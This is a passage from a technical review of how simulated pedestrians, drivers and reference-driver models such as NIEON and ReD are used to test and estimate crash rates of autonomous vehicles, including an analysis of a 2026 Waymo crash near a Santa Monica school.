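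A script can easily send a pedestrian across on a red light, and in one of the language-model scenes others follow the first person over. Simulating rule-breaking realistically is harder. Someone who knowingly crosses on red may watch the traffic closely and wait for a gap. A script in which they step out without looking adds carelessness to rule-breaking, and makes the test much harder than most jaywalkers would. Testers should therefore set rule-breaking and carelessness separately. A convincing model would also need data on when people break a rule, such as how their willingness to cross on red changes with traffic and waiting time.

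People who deliberately interfere with a robot or a driverless taxi are the least well modelled. The language-model scenes include protesters, street performers and salespeople in the roadway, but none of them targets the vehicle under test. The suicidal pedestrian aims only to collide, whereas a person who stands in front of a taxi to trap its passenger, or puts a traffic cone on its bonnet, usually wants the taxi to stop and does not want to get hurt. The nearest existing models are the obstructive visitors in *HuNavSim*, who block a robot's path, and the game-theoretic pedestrians who exploit a car that always yields.

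Testers could use adaptive stress testing to search for such behaviour if they changed the definition of failure. For example, they might look for ways to keep the vehicle stationary for five minutes, with a large penalty for any action that would injure the person. But the method's preference for probable behaviour would be of little help, because someone trying to defeat the vehicle will repeat whatever works, even if it was unusual the first time, and may tell others about it. The usual pass criterion, that the vehicle hits nobody, is also wrong for these tests, because a taxi could meet it while standing still all night with a frightened passenger inside.

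People who interfere with robots often touch them, for example by covering a camera, pushing the robot over or pulling on its arm. A simulator that represents people only as moving obstacles cannot test how a robot responds to such contact. Testers could collect some of the missing data on a closed site by asking volunteers to delay or confuse a slow-moving vehicle or robot without endangering themselves, and then base simulated people on what the volunteers tried.

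## Estimating crash rates with simulated traffic

A search that finds a crash shows that the crash can happen, but not how often. Warner and colleagues made 2,000 runs with random sensor errors and saw no crashes, but that result is still compatible with any crash rate up to about 1 in 670 runs. Hand-picked scenarios don't give a crash rate either, because *TeraSim* (2025) points out that they don't occur in the same proportions as situations in natural driving.

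The direct method is to simulate ordinary traffic, count the crashes and divide by the distance driven. To get a standard error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 crashes. Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Testing a system that crashed at the same rate would therefore take more than 50 million simulated miles.

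### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour common in the simulation, then counts each resulting crash as a small fraction of a crash:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *P*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *x*ᵢ is everything the traffic agents do in run *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if that run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. *P* is the probability of *x*ᵢ in natural traffic, and *q* is its probability in the altered traffic. The weight of the run is *P* ÷ *q*.

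Suppose that drivers make a particular dangerous manoeuvre in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and that the system under test crashes one time in ten when they do. The true rate is 1 crash in 100,000 encounters, so plain simulation needs 10 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator instead makes the manoeuvre happen half the time, 5% of runs end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The relative standard error is then

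√(0.95 ÷ (0.05 × *n*)) = √(19 ÷ *n*)

which falls to 10% after 1,900 runs.

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 10,000,000 | 1,900 |
| Encounters with the manoeuvre | 1,000 | 950 |
| Crashes | 100 | 95 |
| Each crash counts as | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Making the manoeuvre happen every time would cut the number of runs to 900, but the simulation would then miss any crashes that occur in ordinary encounters. The estimate is correct on average only if every kind of run that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing.

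A small chance of sampling a type of crash may not be enough in practice. If the system also has a fault that makes it crash in 1 of 100,000 ordinary encounters, its true crash rate doubles. About 99 times out of 100, a set of 1,900 runs will contain no such crash. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the calculated standard error will still be about 10%. About 1 time in 100, a single crash with a weight of 2 will push the estimate to more than 50 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

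### When the assumed behaviour is wrong

The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the tester knows how people behave. If real drivers make the manoeuvre in 3 of 10,000 encounters instead of 1, the true crash rate is 3 in 100,000, but the simulation will still estimate 1 in 100,000. More runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. After 190,000 runs, the 95% interval would be 0.98 to 1.02 crashes per 100,000 encounters.

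Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, divide the uncertainty into two parts:

total variance = variance from limited data about people + variance from limited simulation

The usual confidence interval includes only the simulation error and omits the error in the manoeuvre's estimated frequency. Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from seeing the manoeuvre 4 times in 40,000 recorded encounters. A count of 4 has a standard error of about 50%. Adding the 10% simulation error brings the total to √(0.5² + 0.1²), or 51%, and unlimited simulation would reduce it only to 50%. To reduce the frequency error to 10%, the tester would need about 100 recorded manoeuvres, which means a million recorded encounters. Importance sampling reduces the amount of simulation needed, but the tester still has to observe real people for long enough to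 estimate how often they make dangerous manoeuvres.

To account for limited data, Huang and colleagues resample the recorded data many times, refit the traffic model to each sample, and recalculate the weights of the existing runs, so no new runs are needed. The spread of the results shows how much the limited data affect the estimate. The method works less well when data are very scarce. In a simple test with 10 recorded values, intervals meant to contain the true setting 95% of the time did so only 85% to 92% of the time. The method also assumes that the traffic model has the right form, so it cannot detect errors caused by behaviour that the model leaves out.

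Behaviour that has zero probability in a simulator never appears, however many runs the tester makes. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), a simple driving program completed 5 million runs of 400 metres in the traffic simulator SUMO without a crash, because SUMO's drivers were designed not to have accidents. Among simulated drivers based on real data, the same program crashed 276 times in 5 million runs. A tester who had only the SUMO result could have concluded with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below 1 in 1.7 million runs. The rate among the drivers based on real data was about 90 times that limit.

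### NeuralNDE

Traffic agents that learn from recordings tend to crash far more often than people do. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) designed a traffic model called NeuralNDE to crash about as often as real drivers. They used roadside sensors to record traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and trained a neural network to predict the movements of up to 32 vehicles together. They trained a second network alongside it to distinguish simulated paths from real ones, which helped keep the traffic realistic over runs of up to an hour.

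NeuralNDE simulates traffic in steps of 0.4 seconds. If the predicted movements would make two vehicles collide in the next step, the program lets the crash happen with a small probability, called the acceptance probability. Otherwise, a safety network changes the movements to prevent it.

Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probability by trial and correction:

new acceptance probability = old acceptance probability × real crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate

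For example, if an acceptance probability of 1% produces 3 crashes per 10,000 km and the real rate is 1.2, the new probability is 0.4%. The researchers repeated this until the simulated and real rates agreed, then adjusted each type of crash separately. If sideswipes made up half of the simulated crashes but a quarter of the real ones, they would halve the acceptance probability for sideswipes.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues adjusted the model until its crash rate and mix of crash types matched the real data, so agreement on these measures shows that the tuning worked but does not test the model. The close match in crash severity and near misses is better evidence, because the adjustments did not fit these directly. They measured near misses by the distance between vehicles and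 by post-encroachment time.

The model also waits until 0.4 seconds before contact to decide whether to prevent a crash, whereas a real driver would usually have begun to brake earlier. A system under test that relies on early signs of yielding may therefore detect misleading ones. The crash statistics come from a single roundabout. Yan and colleagues also modelled another roundabout in Germany, but used it to check only normal driving.

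### Dense reinforcement learning

NeuralNDE makes crashes about as rare as they are in reality, so testing a vehicle in such traffic is slow. Feng and colleagues addressed this by training a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. They based the simulated drivers' natural behaviour on two large collections of driving data recorded by the University of Michigan. At each step, the program identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the one being tested, and the network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while all other vehicles behave naturally.

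Changing so little keeps the weights from varying too widely. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at every step, so small changes compound. If the ratio at each step were equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, then after one minute of driving (600 steps) the weights of two fairly typical runs could differ by a factor of more than 100, and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for crashes that have large weights, since those make the estimate erratic. Most steps are uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. The researchers therefore removed these steps from training, which is what "dense" refers to. On a simulated two-lane motorway, they removed 99.78% of them.

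Training the network on runs it generated itself led to crash rates that were too low. The network could avoid the penalty by no longer producing the crashes that were hard to estimate, which also removed them from its training data. Feng and colleagues instead collected the training runs with a fixed 1% probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments, which kept those crashes in the data.

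The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way.

| Test | Plain simulation | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
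| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car running Autoware drove on an empty test track and received the positions of virtual traffic by radio. The speed-ups in these rows are much larger partly because the traffic was simpler. With the full driver models, the track tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, so the researchers replaced those models with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 is the better guide for realistic traffic. None of these figures include the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the trained network worked about as well with a second driving program without further training.

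To check the method, the researchers compared 234 million plain runs on the two-lane motorway with 3.15 million accelerated ones. The system crashed in 1 of about 310 accelerated runs and 1 of 6.3 million plain runs. The two rates agreed after weighting, but the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check was fairly weak for individual types of crash.

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same estimate as plain simulation in the same traffic. If the simulated drivers cut in too rarely, both methods will underestimate the real crash rate by the same amount.

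### Work since 2023

The Michigan researchers have since combined accelerated testing with traffic tuned to crash records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make their simulated drivers crash by modelling human error. At every step, each driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), explains that the car-following and lane-changing models would not otherwise produce realistic crashes.

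The researchers then scale the probability of each error up or down until the simulated mix of crashes matches the records:

simulated frequency of crash type *k* = Σ *A*ₖᵢ × *I*ᵢ

*A*ₖᵢ is the contribution of error *i* to crash type *k*, and *I*ᵢ is the factor by which Liu and colleagues scale that error. This assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes. This fails when a crash requires two drivers to make the same mistake at once, because doubling the error then quadruples the crashes. The researchers therefore limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment.

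The simulated errors are a simplification. The crash study that the researchers drew on attributes 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep-related causes. Overlooking a vehicle represents recognition failures well, but not bad decisions, such as seeing a car and pulling out anyway.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's urban test track. The tuned traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. In about 3,500 accelerated laps, a newer version of Autoware had an estimated rate of 3,010 crashes per million miles, or about one every 330 miles. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged towards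 it. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

Autoware received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate covers its decisions but not its ability to detect them. The result is also only a mild test of the acceleration, because plain simulation can feasibly cover the roughly 33,000 miles in which a vehicle that crashes every 330 miles would have 100 crashes. A vehicle that crashes about as rarely as a person would be a harder test.

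Other recent work tries to make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also generates risky encounters from crash data. To estimate a crash rate from these simulations, a tester would still need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs.

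### How well crash statistics are known

A crash rate depends on how often drivers make dangerous errors and how often the other driver fails to compensate, but the records don't separate the two. Suppose that real drivers make one such error every 1,000 miles and that the other driver fails to avoid the crash 0.3% of the time, which gives 3 crashes per million miles. If simulated drivers are clumsier and fail 3% of the time, tuning the simulation to match the real crash rate will reduce their errors to one every 10,000 miles. A system under test that fails 1% of the time would then have 1 crash per million miles in simulation but 10 on real roads.

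Near misses help separate the two, because they include errors that somebody compensated for. They are also more common than crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving, contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). If the events are independent, the standard error is about 12% for the number of crashes and under 4% for the number of near-crashes. A tester should therefore match the simulated traffic to both the crash rate and the near-crash rate of real traffic.

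The records and the simulator may also count different things. Yan and colleagues used police reports for their real crash data, but their simulator counts any overlap between two vehicles' outlines as a crash. If only half of all collisions at the roundabout were reported to the police, tuning the simulator to match the reports would make simulated drivers collide half as often as real ones. The system under test would then face drivers who are too careful, while every minor bump of its own would count as a crash.

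Location matters even more. The Ann Arbor roundabout, with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as the state average that Liu and colleagues used. Their simulated track has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights, so real drivers would probably crash there more often than on an average Michigan road. Local figures would be more suitable but are often too sparse. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) cites an average annual crash rate of 0.1%, or one crash in a thousand years, for a 25-square-metre patch of American road.

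Even the average human crash rate differs between sources. Feng and colleagues cite 1.9 crashes per million miles, while Liu and colleagues use 3.0, so a vehicle with 2.5 would be worse than the first average but better than the second. Published benchmarks also change. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) record revisions to the data and methods behind the company's comparison with human drivers. Testers should therefore state which version of a benchmark they used.

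The precision required depends on the decision. If the simulated traffic were wrong by a factor of three, Autoware would still be hundreds of times worse than a human driver, but the same error could easily reverse the conclusion about a vehicle that seemed 20% safer than people. With little extra work, testers can recalculate the weights with each dangerous behaviour three times as common, and then a third as common, and report whether the conclusion changes.

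## Comparing a vehicle with a simulated human driver

A crash rate compares a vehicle with human drivers over many miles, but it does not show whether a person would have avoided a particular crash. To find out, testers rerun the scene in simulation with a model of a human driver, called a reference driver, in the vehicle's place. The result depends on what kind of driver the model represents and how early in the scene it takes control.

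### Average, attentive or careful

Suppose that the car ahead brakes suddenly. One driver in ten is looking away and crashes half the time, while the other nine are watching the road and crash 1% of the time. The average crash rate is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%

A vehicle that crashes in 5% of these cases crashes less often than the average driver but five times as often as an attentive one. The average is the right standard for predicting whether a fleet of such vehicles would reduce crashes, but a poor one for judging a single crash, because a vehicle can meet it while making mistakes that no attentive driver would make.

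An always-attentive reference driver shows how well a sober, alert person could respond once a conflict has begun, and researchers can fit it to measured response times. But it usually enters the scene at the same speed and distance as the system under test, so it cannot show whether a person would have approached more slowly.

A careful and competent driver also keeps out of conflicts, for example by leaving a longer gap or slowing down beside a row of parked cars. This benchmark is the hardest to turn into software, because someone has to decide how much caution is enough. A driver who passed every parked car at walking pace would hardly ever hit a child, but nobody drives that slowly. Regulators still favour this benchmark, and a UN standard from 2026 also compares vehicles with a competent human driver.

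### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* contains the international approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. It uses a simulated "competent and careful" driver to determine which crashes are preventable when another car cuts in, when the car ahead changes lane and reveals something slower, or when the car ahead brakes suddenly. The system must avoid every crash that the simulated driver avoids, so a simulated driver that reacts slowly makes approval easier. The system doesn't have to avoid the other crashes, although it is expected to avoid some of them.

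The regulation offers two models as guidance. One brakes fully or not at all, and the other brakes in proportion to the danger.

| | Full-braking model | Proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a cut-in when | the other car is over 0.375 m from the centre of its lane and time to collision is under 2 s | the gap is shorter than a calculated safe gap |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | – |
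| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) | up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s | about 0.5 s |

The proportional model first checks whether the other car is moving across quickly enough to get in the way. It then compares the gap with the distance it would need if the other car braked as hard as possible:

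safe gap = 0.75 × *v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 4) − *u*² ÷ (2 × 7) + 2

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *u* is the other car's speed, 4 is comfortable braking, 7 is the other car's hardest braking, and the final 2 metres are a margin.

In the motorway merge used throughout, a car travelling at 20 metres per second pulls in 15 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 25. The gap is so far below the safe distance of 70 metres that the proportional model brakes at its full precautionary rate of 4 metres per second squared. The full-braking model does nothing at first, because time to collision is 3 seconds. It reacts when the gap has shrunk to 10 metres, braking hard three-quarters of a second later. Both models avoid a crash, with a minimum gap of about 7 metres for the proportional model and about 3 metres for the full-braking one.

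The result changes if the merging driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The full-braking model then hits the merging car with a speed difference of about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The model's delays cause the crash, rather than the limits of its brakes, since a vehicle that braked immediately at about 4 metres per second squared would avoid it. A tester who relied on this model would nevertheless label the crash unpreventable.

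Olleja and colleagues checked both models against 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in, recorded in SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. One of the models, which the regulation treats as a competent and careful driver, generally braked later than the human drivers had. It crashed in three of the 38 events, although the human drivers had avoided a crash in all of them.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. In a near-crash, by definition, the human driver avoided a collision, so the sample leaves out people who braked too late. A fairer test would include every similar cut-in, whether or not it ended in a crash. The late braking is still a good reason for testers to run both models and examine any scene that the two classify differently.

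### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

Both UN models always wait 0.75 seconds before braking. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, fixed response times tend to be too long for sudden emergencies and too short for ones that develop slowly. Waymo's reference driver is the always-attentive model described at the start, NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

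NIEON's response time starts at the moment of surprise, when something contradicts what the driver expected. The driver responds quickly if a car ahead brakes violently, because this contradicts the expectation at once, but takes longer if a car drifts slowly towards the lane, because the evidence builds up gradually. A separate part of the model then simulates the braking or swerving.

Waymo compared NIEON with its own vehicle in simulations of fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In each simulation, NIEON or the Waymo vehicle replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error.

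| | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's vehicle | 75% | 93% |

Both prevention rates are multiples of one-eighth, which is consistent with a sample of 8 or 16 crashes. In a sample that small, the difference between the two drivers would be only one or two crashes. Waymo also built both the vehicle and the simulated driver it was compared with. The result is encouraging for Waymo, but it is weak evidence that the vehicle generally responds better than an attentive person.

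The comparison with NIEON covers only scenes in which a conflict had already begun. In an earlier study of the same crashes, Waymo's vehicle prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another car turn across its path. The comparison does not measure this kind of foresight, so a vehicle that lacks it can do just as well as one that has it.

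Waymo has since used NIEON to assess new software in thousands of simulated scenes. Some of these scenes began as staged events on a closed track, such as a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd into the vehicle's path. Engineers alter the positions and speeds in simulation to make an emergency more likely. The company reports that its vehicle performs as well as NIEON or better overall.

### How ReD decides to brake or swerve

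NIEON mainly models when a person responds. Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, also models what the person does next and how they change their mind. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, of Waymo and Delft University of Technology, describe ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026).

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to avoid surprise. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not crash, and acts to make those expectations come true. ReD scores each possible plan by its expected free energy, which is lower for better plans:

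expected free energy = −(how well the likely outcome suits the driver + how much the driver would learn)

ReD starts by looking at the other vehicle. It perceives only the angle that the vehicle takes up in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows, the looming described earlier. For a vehicle straight ahead,

looming ≈ width × closing speed ÷ distance²

ReD cannot detect looming below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.003 radians per second and a car 1.8 metres wide starts to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the car is 15 metres away, ReD can detect the looming after less than a tenth of a second. At 40 metres, detection takes about half a second because the closing speed must first reach 2.7 metres per second. ReD's estimate of a car's position is also less certain when the car is farther away, as is the Aalto pedestrian's.

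Next, ReD predicts what the other vehicle will do. It keeps a large set of guesses about the vehicle's position and speed, and projects each guess forward in time with some random variation. This alone would make ReD far too cautious, since any car in the next lane could swerve at any moment. Schumann and colleagues therefore assigned a higher probability to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, a method they call norm-conditioned prediction. Once a vehicle has crossed the centre line, ReD no longer assumes that it will obey the rules, and gives futures in which it stays on the wrong side as much weight as those in which it returns.

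ReD then checks whether its current plan still suits the predicted future. If a collision looks likely, the plan scores badly, and ReD adds that score to a running total of surprise. This process, called evidence accumulation, also determines when some simulated pedestrians step off the kerb. While the total is below a threshold, ReD keeps its plan and extends it by one time step.

When the total reaches the threshold, ReD makes a new plan. It generates possible combinations of steering, braking and accelerating, keeps the most promising, generates more like them, and repeats this a limited number of times. The limit imitates a person's inability to consider every option in a second. ReD then follows the plan with the lowest expected free energy. It takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals. After the first manoeuvre, it continues to accumulate surprise and may plan again.

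In one run, ReD was following a car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, when that car braked hard. ReD took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to change pedals, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds. No setting in the model specifies this total delay, and the same settings produce a different one in another scene.

### ReD compared with people

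Schumann and colleagues tested ReD in three kinds of emergency.

| Scene | Runs of ReD | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 896 in total | Published trends in response time and braking |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | 64 for each of 3 paths | 21 or 22 people for each path |
| Car turns right into the lane without giving way | 96 for each of 2 versions | 26 people for each version |

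Like people, ReD responded later to the car ahead braking if it had started further behind, and braked harder if the situation was more urgent. It crashed only when it had started half a second behind. The published human data do not cover such short gaps, so nobody knows whether those crashes are realistic. The data are also too sparse to check how often ReD chose to swerve.

The scene with the oncoming car came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. On a steep path, the car cut right across the participant's lane, and most people escaped by steering behind it, towards the opposite lane. On a shallow path, it entered only part of the lane, and people steered towards the roadside. On the medium path, it headed straight at them, and most people crashed. ReD reproduced all three patterns. Its typical response times were also close to people's, except on the shallow path, where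 it steered at least half a second too late.

The turning-car scenario provides the best evidence, because the researchers had not used its data to set up the model. The data came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, and the researchers used only each person's first encounter, since people soon learned to expect trouble. Like the human drivers, ReD avoided most crashes when the other car pulled away from a standstill but often crashed when it turned without stopping. ReD's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers' times. However, each version had only 26 people, so the human crash rate is uncertain by up to about 19 percentage points either way.

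#### Crashes that make ReD human

Some of ReD's crashes result from its limited planning. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate on the medium path fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. The benchmark is therefore more demanding when ReD plans more. A vehicle that crashed in 60% of these runs would do better than the standard version of ReD but worse than the version that plans more.

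Other crashes happen because ReD assumes that people obey the rules. Without this assumption, ReD avoided nearly every crash with the turning car, because it no longer predicted that the car would give way. But a driver without it would often brake for harmless traffic.

Removing the random variation from ReD's predictions also prevented every crash with the oncoming car, because ReD became certain of the car's path and swerved early. Schumann and colleagues point out that this works only with hindsight, since the early swerve could have caused a crash if the oncoming driver had returned to their own lane. Testers should therefore run a reference driver against several continuations of the same emergency, because a driver that avoids the crash in one version may have made a lucky guess.

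These results make it doubtful that ReD represents a careful and competent driver, as Waymo says it does. The researchers fitted it to the behaviour of experiment participants, including those who crashed. About one participant in ten hit the car that came round the corner without visibly reacting, possibly because they were distracted, and ReD does not simulate such lapses. In these tests, it is closer to a typical attentive driver than to an exemplary one.

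### What ReD does not yet cover

Schumann and colleagues set ReD's parameters largely by hand, using the same values in all three scenes, and acknowledge that this would be impractical at scale. They also gave ReD only the traffic norms that each scene required, such as staying in lane or giving way. They think a general set of norms is feasible but did not build one, so anyone using this version in a new kind of scene would first have to add the relevant norms. Waymo, by contrast, describes ReD as fully automated, with no hand-coded rules, and potentially suitable for thousands of scenes.

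None of the tests included a pedestrian. ReD's perception works for objects that are straight ahead and getting closer, and the researchers say it needs more visual cues to detect someone entering the street from the side. It also needs more work on people hidden behind other objects. Every test had only one other vehicle, which never reacted to ReD, and all the scenes followed British or North American driving customs.

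Despite these gaps, the model has better support than a fixed delay for scenes in which another car brakes, crosses the centre line or fails to give way, and it can both brake and steer. ADAPT, a neural network trained on recorded driving, was also tested in the scene with the oncoming car and did not match human behaviour well. Waymo has released ReD's research code, but under a non-commercial licence, so a company could not simply adopt it to approve its own products.

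### The Santa Monica crash

A crash on 23 January 2026 showed how much depends on the choice of reference driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to these findings, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. and was empty. It turned left into 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

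Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the company's vehicle hit the girl at under 6 mph and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON. The Robot Report noted that the claim is difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

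A simple calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose that both drivers brake at a steady 8 metres per second squared. The distance each covers while braking before contact is

(speed at the start² − speed at contact²) ÷ (2 × 8)

In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60, 14 mph is 6.26 and 6 mph is 2.68, so

automated car: (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 16 = 3.16 m

attentive human: (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 16 = 1.16 m

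The human starts to brake 2 metres later, or 0.26 seconds later at 7.60 metres per second. Waymo's figure therefore requires a person to be only that much slower than its computer, which is easy to believe. The figure is also sensitive to the delay. A person 0.1 seconds slower than the computer would hit her at about 10 mph, and one 0.42 seconds slower would not brake before contact.

The point of impact also fits the claim. The girl ran from the car's left and had almost passed its right-hand corner when it hit her. A driver who braked later would have reached the same spot about 0.2 seconds sooner. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would have been about half a metre further left and still in front of the car. The lower speed matters for injury, since a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

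#### The approach speed

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late. He argues that models such as NIEON measure the response to a child who has already appeared, but not whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. A child stepping out between cars is a familiar risk during drop-off, he says, and a careful driver would have adjusted to it. Koopman also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

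The same calculation shows how much the objection matters. If the automated car takes 0.5 seconds to reach full braking after the girl appears and the human takes 0.76, she appears about 7 metres ahead. The table shows how fast each driver would hit her from different approach speeds if she were in the way when they arrived.

| Approach speed | Automated car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |
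| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Approaching more slowly would have helped more than reacting faster. An attentive human at 12 mph would have stopped about a metre short of the girl, whereas the automated car at 17 mph hit her. The speeds in the table depend on the assumed delays, but both drivers would still stop in time from 12 mph if the automated car took only a tenth of a second to start braking.

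The table also supports Waymo on one point. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, and a person driving at the limit would have hit the girl before they could brake. Waymo's car was going well below that limit. However, the NTSB places the crash only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Gentle acceleration would take a car from 15 to 17 mph over that distance, so the published figures don't show that Waymo's car broke the lower limit. They also don't show whether the car was going slowly because of the children or because it had just turned the corner.

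Whether a careful human would have done better therefore depends on how fast careful humans drive past that queue, which neither Waymo nor Koopman has measured. A tester could record drivers' speeds there during drop-off on several mornings. If most drivers passed at 20 mph, Waymo could fairly claim that its car did better than ordinary drivers. If careful drivers slowed to 12 mph, the car fell short of their standard, however quickly it braked.

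#### What ReD could add

Waymo later said that ReD can model this kind of foresight, or "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. The claim has some basis, because ReD builds on an earlier active inference model, described in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*. According to Schumann and colleagues, that model deals with driving around objects that block the view. A simulated driver of this kind can slow down because of uncertainty about what is behind a parked van.

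But the tests in *Nature Communications* all concern responses to another vehicle that suddenly causes a conflict. None of them includes a hidden pedestrian or compares the speed ReD chooses near a school with the speed people choose. Before testers use ReD to judge a crash like the one in Santa Monica, someone needs to show that it slows down for a queue of cars outside a school about as much as a careful person does. If it didn't slow down, the simulated driver would again start at 17 mph.

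#### The investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is examining the question that Koopman raised. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off. The agency is also examining how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave in and around school zones, including their speed.

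NHTSA later asked Waymo for all its simulations and analyses of the incident, along with the measures and criteria it had used. Those records could show which reference driver produced the 14 mph figure and when it took over. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query in November 2026 into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses.

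Testers can avoid a similar dispute by running the reference driver twice. In the first run, the driver takes over when the hazard appears, at the vehicle's own speed, so the comparison covers only how well each responds. In the second, the driver takes over a block earlier and chooses its own speed. A vehicle that does better than the driver in the first run but worse in the second needs to slow down before the hazard appears, not just brake faster afterwards.

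## Finding what simulated people leave out

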